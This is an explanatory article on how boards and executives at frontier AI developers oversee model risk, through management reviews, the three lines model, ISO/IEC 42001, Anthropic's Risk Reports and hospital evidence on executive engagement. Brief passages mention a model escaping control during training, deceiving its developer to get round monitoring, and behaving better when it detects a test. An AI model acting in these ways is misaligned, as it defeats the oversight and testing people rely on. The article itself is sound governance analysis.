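# Board and management oversight of AI risk at frontier developers

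## Boards, executives and the risks an AI developer has to manage

Board and management oversight of AI risk is the internal arrangements an AI developer uses to judge how dangerous a model is and decide whether to train, use or release it. It matters most at frontier developers, the companies that train models that are among the most capable of the day. One common tool is the management review, a scheduled meeting at which top executives examine a set list of information on risk and record decisions, owners and deadlines. The fixed schedule is meant to keep leaders paying attention to risk. Whether it does, and what else a company needs for such meetings to matter, depends a good deal on who in the company holds which powers.

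### Who oversees and who manages

A company's board of directors is legally responsible for overseeing it. The board appoints the chief executive, who is the most senior person in charge of operations, and can dismiss them. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, describes the usual division of labour in its corporate governance principles (2023). The board guides strategy, monitors the top executives and sets the company's risk appetite, meaning the types and amount of risk it will accept in pursuit of its goals. Managers then run the company within those limits.

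Managers make decisions, such as giving a model another month of testing, and directors oversee them. Directors ask what the tests found, whether they measured the right thing and whether the company kept to its own limits, and then back the manager or send the question back. The division between the two roles varies by company. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body, noted in its 2020 paper on the three lines model that some boards are more "hands on" than others, and that in some countries the chief executive may sit on the board or even chair it. The OECD regards separating the posts of chief executive and chair as good practice because it helps the board decide independently of management.

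Many directors are non-executives, meaning they hold no management job at the company and give it only part of their time. Directors form committees to examine subjects in more depth than the full board can. Examples are an audit committee for accounts and controls, and a risk committee, which financial companies commonly must have. A committee's charter is the document that sets its task, membership, procedures and powers, including whether it can demand documents, hire outside experts or stop a release, or can only advise. Under the OECD's principles, the whole board stays responsible for a decision even where a committee did the work, unless the law provides otherwise. Such committees are still rare at AI developers. Three of 12 had a board-level committee overseeing risk, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

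### The three lines model

Below the board, many large companies use the three lines model to manage risk. It separates the people who take and manage risks from those who monitor and challenge them, and both groups from those who audit the result. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) describes what each line could look like at an AI company.

The first line is the people doing the work, such as a research team training a new model. In Schuett's scheme, the team's lead is responsible for the model's risks as well as its performance. The team tests the model, trains it to behave more safely and restricts who can use it. Responsibility passes up from the lead through middle managers to a single executive, such as the chief technology officer. Schuett advises against splitting it between two executives because that dilutes it. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*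 (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "risk owner" for the named person responsible for managing a particular risk.

A risk team forms the second line. It supports the researchers with expertise and procedures, and it also challenges their claims. If the research team reports that its model cannot help anyone make a pathogen, the risk team asks who tried, for how long, and whether they used a version that still refused dangerous requests. A chief risk officer usually leads this work, and Campos and colleagues want that officer to own no risks, so that the adviser and the decision-maker are different people. However, the IIA pointed out that second-line staff are never fully independent of management, whatever the reporting lines, because they support management's decisions.

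The third line is internal audit, a unit that tests whether controls work and reports to both the board and executives. In the pathogen case, an auditor would check whether the researchers ran the tests that company policy requires and whether the risk team's objections were answered, without having to repeat the experiment. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) contrasts the chief risk officer, who reports to the board on the level of risk, with the head of audit, who tells the board how far to trust that report.

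The Three Lines Model probably dates from the late 1990s or early 2000s, and it spread after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, when bank regulators began recommending it. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% of those who knew the model reported that their organisation followed it. In 2022, Schuett found no sign that the big technology companies or the AI labs did. The *Statements of Position* of the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) now include a new version, published on July 8, 2026, which treats the board as its main audience. Mims (2026) explains in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* that the basic structure is the same. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for developers to meet their duties under the AI Act, divides responsibilities similarly. Its signatories must assign oversight,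 ownership, monitoring and assurance of risk, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

The popularity of the three lines model is weak evidence that it works, but little better evidence exists. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. One study of Denmark's 500 largest companies linked closer adherence to first- and second-line practices with better financial results, but this does not show that the model reduces risk. Researchers cannot easily run randomised trials on company structures, and no two companies implement the model alike. Critics point to banks where the first line was rewarded for profit, the second lacked the skill or independence to object, and everyone felt safer than they were. Schuett quotes one critical summary: "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". Schuett responds that these are faults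 of implementation. That may be right, but it also means that a board can learn very little from an organisation chart showing three lines.

### The decisions that need oversight

Five kinds of decision carry most of the risk. The earliest is whether to start a large training run, the long and expensive computation that produces a new model. Campos and colleagues argue that a model could escape its developer's control while still in training, so they want most of the risk work done before the final run begins. Starting early also leaves time to build strong security, before the developer is under pressure to meet a release date. Developers can also use scaling laws, the regular relationships between a model's performance and its size, data and computing power, to forecast which danger levels the model is likely to reach.

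Developers also have to manage the risks of using their own models internally. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicts that the most advanced future systems will be used first inside the companies that build them. Staff may give an internal model privileged access and high-stakes work without anyone outside seeing the result. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) contrasts this with medicine, where drug companies must send the US regulator their trial protocols before testing starts. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) observes that outsiders know far less about how developers decide on internal use than about how they decide on release.

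Release is the most visible decision, and it usually has more than two options. A company can open access gradually, admit only vetted users, or keep the model on its own servers. It can also publish the weights, the numbers adjusted in training that make up the finished model. The company can't undo publication because anyone may keep a copy, and they can remove the safeguards by training it further.

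Theft of the weights has much the same effect, so developers must separately decide which attackers to secure them against and how much money and inconvenience to accept. The fifth decision is how to respond to incidents. California SB 53 (2025), a state law on frontier AI, requires a developer to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Critical safety incidents include injuries resulting from stolen weights or from loss of control of a model. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get round monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

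### What a safety framework does

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it assesses and manages severe risks from its models. SB 53 requires one from developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models using more than a set amount of computing power. They must follow the framework, review it every year and publish a justification for any material change. The law covers catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of a specified kind, such as an attack with a biological weapon.

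The core of a framework is a set of if-then rules. If tests show that a model has reached a certain level of a dangerous ability, the company must have certain protections in place before it goes further. Campos and colleagues describe how to derive such a rule from a risk tolerance, the level of risk a company undertakes not to exceed. In their made-up example, the company aims to keep the chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year. Experts then work through the steps by which a model could contribute to such damage and arrive at a pair of thresholds, one for ability and one for protection. Once a model solves 60% of Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, the company must maintain a stated level of security. Any two of tolerance, ability and protection determine the third. If the company cannot reach the required protection, it stops development until it can.

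The weak point in AI developers' risk management is risk tolerance, the level of risk considered acceptable. In aviation, the regulator sets it at less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. In early 2025, Campos and colleagues knew of no AI developer that had stated a tolerance in this form. Each company's choice of protections implied one, but outsiders could not tell what it was. Directors are in much the same position. They are responsible for setting the company's risk appetite, but without a stated figure they have little to judge management against.

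### Why these risks are hard to oversee

The figures a board receives about an AI model's abilities may be wrong even when everyone involved is honest. Overall performance improves fairly smoothly as developers add data and computing power, but particular abilities can appear abruptly. Some researchers doubt that this abruptness is a basic property of scaling. Schuett adds that no company can test for every relevant ability, and that users have discovered some long after release. A model that can tell a test from real use may also behave better in the test.

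The harm may also fall on people with no connection to the company. Boards are used to risks that come back to the company as lawsuits, fines or lost customers, and Schuett found in 2022 that risk teams at big technology companies mostly dealt with those. A pandemic or an attack on a power grid would land on strangers. The OECD expects directors to treat such people fairly, but their duty runs to the company and its shareholders. (Some AI developers have become public benefit corporations, a legal form that obliges directors to weigh a stated public purpose as well.)

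Directors also depend on the people they supervise for information. Part-time directors learn what a model can do from executives, who learn it from researchers. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, because the board is legally responsible but relies on staff for the facts. Boards in every industry face this problem, but it is worse at frontier AI developers because a director with a career in finance or law has little independent sense of whether a test result is alarming.

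Several frameworks commit the developer to pause if its protections fall short. A pause is extremely expensive, so the people who judge whether the protections are good enough have strong financial reasons to find that they are. The team that built the model often also runs the tests during training, and Schuett warns that it may unintentionally play down a worrying result.

### From a test result to the boardroom

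An invented case shows how these pressures combine. A developer's framework contains the hacking rule above, which says that if a model scores 60% on the test set, stronger security must be in place before it goes to customers. The newest model scores 54%. The engineer who ran the test adds a note that the model had only basic tools and that better ones might add ten points, enough to pass the threshold. Information can be lost at each of the following points.

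1. Before any testing, the research team chooses what to test. It covers hacking and biology and leaves out sabotage of the company's own code. If the model is good at sabotage, nobody further up will hear of it.

2. The research lead, who wants the model released, writes the report. "Better tools might add ten points" becomes "results may vary with tools".

3. The risk team receives the report without the raw logs. It may not realise that it sees only what the researchers chose to show, a barrier that Schuett lists among the known weaknesses of the three lines. It asks about the tools, hears that a retest would take two weeks, and marks the result amber.

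4. Two layers of managers fold that result into a one-page summary of nine risks. Campos and colleagues describe how the incentive to pass on good news filters out the bad at each level of management. The amber mark survives, but the reason for it does not.

5. The executives meet three weeks before the planned launch. The chief risk officer asks for the retest, and the chief executive approves the release on condition that the retest follows. The minutes name no owner and no date, so the condition lapses.

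6. The chief executive tells the board's committee that the model stayed below the threshold, which is true. The directors hear nothing of the objection or the condition, unless the chief risk officer or the head of audit can speak to them without going through the chief executive.

7. The committee's chair sums up for the full board in two minutes. Directors outside the committee learn that it raised no concerns.

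8. After release, customers connect the model to better tools and it passes 60%. The signs are scattered across usage logs, support tickets and a security team's chat. The drafters of the EU code's *Safety & Security Chapter* warn that such information is often lost, overwritten or fragmented by the time a developer notices a serious incident, and they want companies to keep track of it beforehand. This company did not, and when the board asks after a break-in what the staff knew at launch, nobody can find the engineer's note.

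## How a periodic management review works

In the invented case, the executives approved a release on the condition that a retest would follow, but the condition lapsed because nobody was responsible for it. Companies hold management reviews partly to prevent such lapses. At each review, executives check the status of the actions they ordered at the previous one. For AI, the international standard for these reviews is clause 9.3 of ISO/IEC 42001.

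### The review in ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) is an international standard that contains requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and processes an organisation uses to set and pursue goals for its AI work. The system runs on a repeating cycle of planning, doing, checking and acting (*Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, 2026). The management review is part of the checking stage, alongside performance measurement and internal audit.

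Top management has to carry out the review. The standard defines top management as the person or group who "directs and controls" the organisation at the highest level, which in most companies means the chief executive and the other senior executives. The standard calls a board of directors a "governing body" and does not require it to carry out the review. Where the management system covers only part of an organisation, top management means the people who run that part. A large technology company could therefore set up a system for its cloud division and hold every required review without the group's chief executive taking part.

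Companies must hold the meetings at planned intervals of their own choosing. startiso's *Module 5*, a guide for companies seeking certification, describes quarterly or annual reviews as typical.

ISO's management standards share their clause numbers and much of their wording, so guidance on one helps in reading the others. The Art of Service's *ISO 27001:2022 9.3.2* lists the information that executives must consider under the sister standard for information security. At an AI developer, the common items would look like this:

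1. The status of actions from earlier reviews. If the executives ordered a retest in March, the June meeting checks whether it happened.

2. Changes inside or outside the company that affect the management system, such as a new law, a rival's release or the departure of half the security team.

3. Changes in what interested parties need and expect. The standard counts anyone whom a decision can affect, which takes in people who have never used the product. However, the company decides which of them are relevant and which of their requirements it will address.

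4. Performance, including trends in measurements, audit results and nonconformities, which are failures to meet a requirement. One late safety test may be bad luck, while five in a row suggest that the testing team is too small.

5. Opportunities for improvement.

The information security list also includes the findings of the risk assessment and progress on the plan for dealing with those risks, and a review of frontier AI would almost certainly need both.

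The review must end in decisions. Under ISO 9001, the related standard for quality management, these cover improvements, changes to the management system and the resources it needs, according to 9001Simplified's *ISO 9001 Management Review*. The company must also keep a record of the results. Certify Consulting, which advises companies on ISO 9001, tells clients that auditors look for decisions with owners and deadlines, and for proof at the next review that someone carried them out. The frequent gaps it lists include actions that a company has written down but neither closed nor escalated, as happened with the retest.

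All these decisions concern the management system, and none has to address whether a particular model is safe enough to release. The standard requires a company to set criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks, but it doesn't specify what they should be, so a developer with very lax criteria could still hold excellent reviews. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* notes that the substance of the criteria has to come from context, contracts or law. The standard also lets "designated management" accept the risks that remain after treatment, so that decision may never reach the top executives, let alone the board. Sajewski (2024), in *What Are the ISO 42001 Requirements?*, recommends reporting the reviews to the board, mainly so that the system keeps its funding.

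### What NIST adds

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework with similar provisions. Govern 1.5 calls for an organisation to plan ongoing monitoring and periodic review of its risk management, assign the roles and decide how often to review. Like ISO, NIST doesn't set a frequency. Govern 2.3 is closer to what a frontier developer needs, because it makes executive leadership responsible for decisions about the risks of developing and deploying the AI systems themselves.

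NIST has also published a table matching its framework to the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001. The table pairs Govern 2.3 with all three parts of the management review clause. But it pairs Manage 1.1, which calls for determining whether development or deployment should proceed, with guidance on responsible development and use. A company could follow both the framework and the standard closely and still decide on its releases outside the management review.

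### Which developers hold certificates

Private auditing firms, not ISO, inspect companies and issue the certificates, which run on a three-year cycle of initial audit, surveillance and recertification. According to CEPA, a think tank that covers technology policy, holders in 2026 include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and IBM.

The certificates differ in what they cover. Anthropic (2025) announced certification of its AI management system in January 2025. OpenAI's certificate covers its consumer and business AI products and models, according to Bright Defense's *ISO 42001 Moves From AI Standard To Vendor Requirement*, which cites the company's security page. Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* lists Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app. These are all customer products, and the list does not mention training runs or models that only Google's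 staff can use. ISO's *Harmonized structure for MSS with guidance for use*, a draft guide for writers of these standards, says that a management system's credibility depends on where the organisation sets its boundaries, and that the description of those boundaries should not mislead.

Even a certificate with a wide scope would show only that an auditor had examined how the company manages AI. *CEDAR-42001* (2026), which deals with AI in physical equipment, stresses that conformity with the standard does not certify the safety or security of a deployed system. A certificate is decent evidence that management reviews take place and are recorded, but much weaker evidence that the executives saw a worrying test result and understood it.

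### Anthropic's Risk Reports

The closest public equivalent at a frontier developer is Anthropic's series of Risk Reports, which assess the risks from its models and the measures against them. The process is set out in version 3.4 of Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, 2026. It has much in common with clause 9.3, but it consists of documents and approvals, and the policy does not mention a standing executive meeting.

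Anthropic has committed to publishing a report every three to six months. Each report describes its models and activities as of a "coverage date" no more than 30 days before publication. It covers every publicly deployed model and any internal model that Anthropic has judged could pose significantly greater risks than the models in an earlier report. The greater risk must come either from automating research or from misalignment in high-stakes settings, where a model with aims its developer did not intend could do serious damage. The internal models covered include, at a minimum, any that do large-scale, fully autonomous research.

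A report must explain which catastrophic risks Anthropic assessed and how it chose them, what the tests found, and which protections were in place. It then estimates the remaining risk, for each threat and overall, and explains whether the benefits justify it. The backward-looking part is most like a management review. Anthropic has to report where its protections departed from the previous report and which safety goals it missed. It must also review its decisions since the last report to use new models internally, and discuss whether they still look reasonable given what it has learned since.

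Internal experts assess the risks and write a draft report. Colleagues check it for weak methods and missing evidence, and trusted outsiders usually comment too. The report and comments then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release. They then send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and elect a majority of its directors.

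Directors therefore usually hear of the decision once the executives have made it. The exception is when a marginal risk argument plays a major role, meaning that Anthropic justifies going ahead partly because other companies' models already pose similar risks. In that case the board and the LTBT must both approve the report. The internal comments are a valuable part of the package. In the invented case, two layers of managers removed the reason for the amber mark before the executives ever met. Directors who receive the critics' own words have some protection against that, provided the critics saw the raw results themselves. Anthropic also gives the unredacted report to at least 200 employees, some of whom will know if it leaves something out. (The policy provides for external review as well, in some cases.)

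Anthropic must publish an analysis between Risk Reports in two cases. The first is when it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than every model whose main risks it has already analysed in public. The second is when it determines that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks, from misalignment or automated research, than any model it has analysed in public. It then has 30 days to publish, counted from the determination and not from the model's first use, so a slow determination delays the analysis. The policy's steps for executive approval and for informing the board apply to Risk Reports, but it sets out no matching steps for these shorter analyses.

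Alongside the reports, Anthropic keeps a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. It shares the roadmap with all full-time employees, the board and the LTBT, and publishes a redacted version. The goals are not binding, but the company has committed to grading its progress openly and to "strive to avoid" making a goal easier simply because it failed to reach it. The roadmap is meant to force several departments to do work that may conflict with their commercial priorities. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that it had met two goals: launching a set of ambitious security research projects and finishing an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards.

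Williams and Freund of GovAI, a research organisation, welcomed both documents, but in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* they point out the obvious weakness that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Most management reviews have the same weakness. A clause 9.3 review is also a company's assessment of itself, although an outside auditor at least checks that it took place.

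### The deadline Anthropic missed by three days

Anthropic once changed its testing schedule just after missing a deadline. The first version of its policy, from September 2023, required it to test its models for dangerous abilities every three months. In October 2024 the company disclosed, in a published review of its own compliance, that it had finished its latest tests three days late (Anthropic, 2026). A new version of the policy, which took effect the day the review was published, extended the interval to six months.

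The delay hardly mattered, and Anthropic judged that it posed minimal risk. The company said it lengthened the interval because the old one had pushed teams to put frequent testing ahead of testing thoroughly and improving their methods. The self-review gives this some support, since some of the tests had left out basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Leaving these out can make a model look weaker than it is, which would misinform executives even if they received the results on time.

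The objection is that the company that missed the deadline also chose the remedy, and its choice lightened its own duty. It could have hired more testers, or kept a short check every three months and run the thorough tests less often. A fixed date is valuable largely because nobody can move it when it becomes inconvenient. Critics made a broader complaint of this kind in 2026, when Anthropic rewrote the whole policy and dropped its implied promise to pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the rewrite broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions.

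Anthropic's reason seems plausible for testing, because good tests of dangerous abilities take time and a rushed one may be worse than none. But executives can meet more often than the company tests. A meeting halfway through a six-month round of tests could review incidents, overdue actions and early results.

### Calendar reviews and triggered reviews

A review on a fixed date does not depend on anyone deciding that something is wrong. This makes it good at catching slow problems, such as a safeguard that staff have gradually stopped maintaining. But dangerous developments can occur between reviews, so many schemes also name events that trigger one. Companies following ISO/IEC 42001 repeat their risk assessments at planned intervals or when something significant changes, as Sajewski explains. Anthropic's 2024 policy combined its six-month period with a trigger based on a fourfold increase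 in "effective compute", a measure that counts both extra computing power and more efficient algorithms.

Capability triggers target the danger most directly, but someone has to decide whether a model has reached the threshold. Under Anthropic's earlier policy, crossing a threshold could lead to very costly protections or even a pause. Williams and Freund report that, in the company's view, this gave it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed one. Thresholds are also hard to define. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research twice between April and July 2026, and admitted that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

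A release is much easier to recognise, and it gives executives a real decision to make, but it comes late. Staff may have been using the model internally for months by then, and the launch date puts pressure on everyone at the review. Incidents provide evidence that no laboratory test can, but only after something has gone wrong. Near misses are more useful in this respect, if staff report them.

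AI capabilities can grow substantially between two calendar reviews. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. If the trend holds, the time horizon grows by a factor of 2^(t/3.6) over t months. The last column below applies this formula to a model with a ten-hour time horizon at the time of a review.

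| Months between reviews | Growth in time horizon | Ten hours becomes about |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.8 times | 18 hours |
| 6 | 3.2 times | 32 hours |
| 12 | 10 times | 100 hours |

Doubling the interval between reviews squares the growth factor, so an annual review is far worse than a six-monthly one. Growth between reviews also depends heavily on the pace of progress. If the doubling time were seven months, growth over six months would be a factor of about 1.8, the same as over three months at the current rate. If progress speeds up, an interval that was reasonable when a company chose it can become too long.

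Written reports can also be out of date when they are published. Anthropic's reports describe the company as it was up to 30 days earlier. If the next report comes six months later, the information in the old one may be seven months old by then, long enough for growth of about 3.8 times. Oversight therefore depends heavily on the analyses between reports, which are meant to fill this gap.

These figures measure capability, not risk. METR's tasks are largely software work, and a model that can program for longer isn't necessarily better at helping someone make a pathogen. Risk also depends on who can use a model, what it has access to and how good the safeguards are, so it could fall while capability grows. It could also jump after a small improvement that crosses an important threshold. The trend is also an average, while each company's models improve in steps. Still, executives who meet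 once a year are relying on an assessment of models much weaker than the ones they now have.

A sensible compromise is for management to meet every three months and let triggers bring a meeting forward but never delay one. Anthropic already updates its board quarterly on reports that staff may have broken the policy. The thorough tests can run less often, as long as managers learn at each meeting how old the latest results are.

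### A specimen agenda

The agenda below is an invented example for a developer that reviews its risks every three months. It combines ISO's list of inputs with the backward-looking parts of Anthropic's Risk Reports. The chief executive chairs the meeting, and the chief risk officer sends out the papers a week before. The head of internal audit attends as an observer, and the people who ran the tests are available to answer questions.

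| Input | Question | Decision | Owner | Deadline | What must go to the board |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions from the last review, with evidence of completion | Which are late, and did a release go ahead while one was open? | Close, extend with a written reason, or stop the work that depends on it | Chief risk officer | At the meeting | Any safety action that is late for a second time |
| Test results, with the testers' own notes and the date of each test | What did the tests leave out, and how much better might the model do with better tools? | Accept the result or order a retest | Research lead | Before release, and within two weeks | Any result within ten points of a threshold, with the notes attached |
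| List of models in internal use, and what each can access | Is any of them more capable than the models already assessed? | Continue, restrict access or withdraw | Chief technology officer | Five working days | Any model in use without a current assessment |
| Audit findings and changes to safeguards | Do the protections described last time still work? | Repair, or accept the gap until a fixed date | Head of security | 30 days | Every gap accepted in a protection that the safety framework requires |
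| Incidents, near misses and staff reports | What did the last risk assessment get wrong? | Reopen the assessment or record why not | Head of incident response | Ten working days, or sooner if the law requires it | Serious incidents at once, the rest in a quarterly summary |
| Training plans and capability forecasts | Which thresholds might a model reach before the next review? | Fund the protections, delay the training run or bring the next review forward | Chief technology officer | Before the run starts | Any forecast crossing for which protections are not ready |
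| Overall assessment of the remaining risk | Is it within the limits the board has set, and who disagrees? | Proceed, proceed on conditions, or stop | Chief executive | At the meeting | The decision, its conditions and any dissent in the dissenter's own words |

The last column matters most to directors because it limits management's discretion over what the board hears. Clause 9.3 has no equivalent. Anthropic has a partial version, since its board receives every Risk Report and must hear promptly of any confirmed breach of the policy that involves a material safety risk. Williams and Freund suggest that the company could also require board approval before deploying models above a certain capability level.

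In the invented case, the new model scored 54% against a threshold of 60%. Under this agenda, a result that close to the threshold goes to the board, along with the engineer's note about better tools. The research lead has two weeks to run the retest, and the model can't be released until it is done. If the lead misses the date, the delay is the first item at the next review.

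## Do periodic reviews keep senior leaders engaged?

Putting a late retest on the chief executive's agenda every three months can't make them care about it. The evidence on whether regular reviews keep leaders engaged is mixed, and most of it comes from hospitals and factories. In two randomised studies, hospital executives visited front-line staff to ask about safety. One study found no measurable effect on average, and the other found slight harm. Some studies of certified safety systems, which include management reviews, find fewer injuries, but they do not show how much of the improvement comes from the reviews.

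### What counts as engagement

Attendance is the easiest sign of engagement to record, but the least informative. Hopkins reports in *Management walk-arounds* that some companies write a number of site visits into senior managers' performance agreements. In 2010, four company VIPs arrived on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig for one of these tours. The well blew out about seven hours later, while they were still touring. Hopkins recounts that for hours there had been signs of oil and gas rising past the barriers. Such visitors often think of safety as "slips, trips and falls" and pay less attention to the hazards that can destroy a rig. The equivalent at an AI developer would be an executive who asks at every review whether staff have finished their security training, but never asks what a model could do with better tools.

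Better measures record what executives do with the information. Each of them can still mislead.

| Sign of engagement | What to record | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Minutes spent on each item, and which executives stayed for it | A long discussion may be about the wording of a press statement |
| Questions | Questions that go beyond the summary, such as what a test left out | Staff may have supplied the questions |
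| Resources moved | People, money or computing power shifted to a safety problem | The company may have planned the shift anyway |
| Problems closed | Share of actions that an auditor confirms as finished | Managers may choose easy problems |
| Decisions changed | Difference between what staff recommended before the meeting and what executives decided | A good recommendation needs no change |

Closed problems and changed decisions are the strongest evidence that senior leaders are engaged, because it is hard to achieve either by sitting quietly through a meeting. But a low rate of changed decisions does not prove that executives are disengaged. A research lead who expects hard questions may repeat a test before the meeting, leaving nothing for the executives to change.

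### The case for a fixed date

The best-known theoretical argument for periodic reviews comes from the management scholar William Ocasio, who proposed the "attention-based view of the firm" in 1997. Executives can attend to only a few issues at once, so what a company does depends on which issues reach them. Which issues reach them depends on the company's channels, meaning its meetings, reports and procedures. A product launch has plenty of channels, since customers, investors and the sales team all bring it up. A slow decline in the quality of safety testing may have none unless a periodic review provides one.

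The theory also suggests that periodic reviews have a limited effect, because they compete for executives' attention with everything else on the calendar. If executives discuss revenue every week and safety once a quarter, most of their attention will still go to revenue.

Robert Simons of Harvard Business School distinguished between diagnostic and interactive control systems, a difference that matters for how to run the meeting. In a diagnostic system, executives set targets and look only at the exceptions. In an interactive one, they regularly discuss the figures face to face with the people below them and challenge the data, the assumptions and the plans. The same report can serve either purpose. If a model scored 54% on a hacking test with a threshold of 60%, executives in a diagnostic review would mark it as below the threshold and move on. In an interactive review, they would ask the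 engineer how much better the model might do with other tools.

Simons thought that interactive control suited uncertainties that could upset a company's whole strategy, a description that fits frontier AI risk fairly well. But it takes a lot of executives' time, and Simons argued that they can run very few systems this way at once, so a company that wants an interactive safety review may have to handle something else more mechanically. Neither theory shows that scheduling a review makes leaders pay attention, and Simons's work implies that two companies with identical agendas could get very different results.

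### How a review turns into ritual

The opposing argument is that companies often adopt a procedure on paper while their daily practice stays the same, which sociologists call decoupling. John Meyer and Brian Rowan described the pattern in 1977. Yin and Schmeidler (2009) write in *Why Do Standardized ISO 14001 Environmental Management Systems Lead to Heterogeneous Environmental Outcomes?* that decoupling is more likely when a company wants to look legitimate to outsiders than when it wants to work better. They cite earlier research on quality standards that identified "ceremonial integrators", companies that met the requirements superficially and changed their work as little as possible.

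Decoupling seems to be common. Yin and Schmeidler surveyed US facilities certified to ISO 14001, an environmental standard that also requires management reviews. About 40% reported building the standard into their daily operations to a large or very large extent. About 32% had done so to a medium extent or less, including nearly 11% that admitted to little or no effort. The true share of systems that exist mostly on paper could well be higher. The respondents were the facilities' own environmental managers, who had reason to make the system look good. Only about 13% of those contacted replied, and managers who were ashamed of their systems may have been less likely to do so.

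AI developers have similar incentives, since business customers ask for ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. Decoupling can also happen without bad faith. Executives may start out interested, see the same risks rated amber every quarter, and gradually stop reading the papers.

### Two experiments with hospital executives

Hospitals have tested a practice similar to a management review, called a "walk round", in which senior executives make scheduled visits to a ward, ask staff about dangers to patients and arrange fixes. The main difference is that the executives hear directly from front-line staff, while a management review usually relies on papers that have passed through several managers. If anything, this should make walk rounds better for learning about problems.

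*The effect of executive walk rounds on nurse safety climate attitudes* (Thomas, Sexton and colleagues, 2005) reported a trial at one teaching hospital in Texas. The researchers randomly assigned 11 units to receive visits from executives and 12 to receive none. One of six executives visited each of the 11 units about every four weeks, three times in all, for 30 to 60 minutes, and asked questions such as whether there had been any near misses. The researchers then surveyed staff about the safety climate, meaning their attitudes to safety at the hospital and to how leaders handled it. On a 100-point scale, nurses averaged 78.3 in the visited units and 77.9 in the others, a difference well within what chance would produce (P = 0.85).

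Thomas and colleagues nevertheless concluded that walk rounds improve the attitudes of nurses who take part. Nurses who attended a session scored 81.0, compared with 74.9 for control-unit nurses who had not. But the trial randomised units rather than individual nurses, and because the visits happened during the day, attendance depended mainly on who worked day shifts. Day staff may have felt differently about safety to begin with, so the comparison can't establish that walk rounds improved attitudes, though they may have.

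The lack of an overall effect isn't strong evidence of failure either. The study was small and the visits went on for only three months. Some nurses from control units attended sessions while working elsewhere, and the hospital applied several of the resulting fixes everywhere, which would have helped the control units too.

Tucker and Singer (2013), in *The Effectiveness of Management-By-Walking-Around*, ran a much larger study and got a more worrying result. They randomly chose 24 of 92 US hospitals for an 18-month programme and used the other 68 for comparison. In each cycle, four senior managers, such as the chief executive and the heads of medicine and nursing, visited one part of the hospital. Each watched a different person or process for 30 minutes to two hours. They also held an open meeting about safety, then met local staff to decide what to fix and who would be responsible. A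 cycle took about three months, and then the managers moved to another area.

Nurses rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, whether quality and safety were improving. Average ratings fell from 3.78 to 3.69 in the 56 areas with the programme and stayed at about 3.8 in 138 comparable areas without it. After adjustment for hospital size, finances and other factors, the change in ratings was 0.17 points worse in the areas with the programme, a small but statistically significant effect.

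Senior managers mostly carried out the programme, visiting 91% of the participating areas. On average, each area identified 19 problems and acted on 11. Tucker and Singer suspect that the visits did harm by raising hopes that managers then failed to meet. If so, asking staff for their concerns and ignoring some of them can be worse than not asking.

The result warrants caution because four of the 24 hospitals in the programme and 20 of the 68 in the comparison group dropped out or failed to complete it, and only 39% of the staff contacted answered the final survey. The hospitals also refused to share data on safety incidents, so the result reflects nurses' opinions rather than harm to patients. Nurses who had just listed 19 problems may have become better at noticing them. Similarly, a good review at an AI developer might make staff more worried.

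Random assignment makes both studies valuable because it stops better-run units or hospitals from selecting themselves into the programme. But each study tested visits, discussions and fixes together. They also measured the effect of executive attention on staff, without measuring whether the schedule kept the executives interested or whether their questions improved from the first visit to the last.

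### Do executives keep going?

The evidence on whether programmes last is thin and discouraging. Tucker and Singer cite earlier research on seven hospitals that started walk rounds, only two of which kept them going for three years. Those two reported a better safety climate, but the research gave no results for the five that stopped. Looking only at programmes that last will therefore give too favourable a picture.

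Leadership turnover is another threat. Two of the hospitals that failed to complete Tucker and Singer's programme had lost many of their senior managers. A standing review should in principle survive such departures better than one executive's enthusiasm, because new managers inherit the date, the agenda and the list of open actions. But these two hospitals failed to finish even with a defined programme and researchers checking on them.

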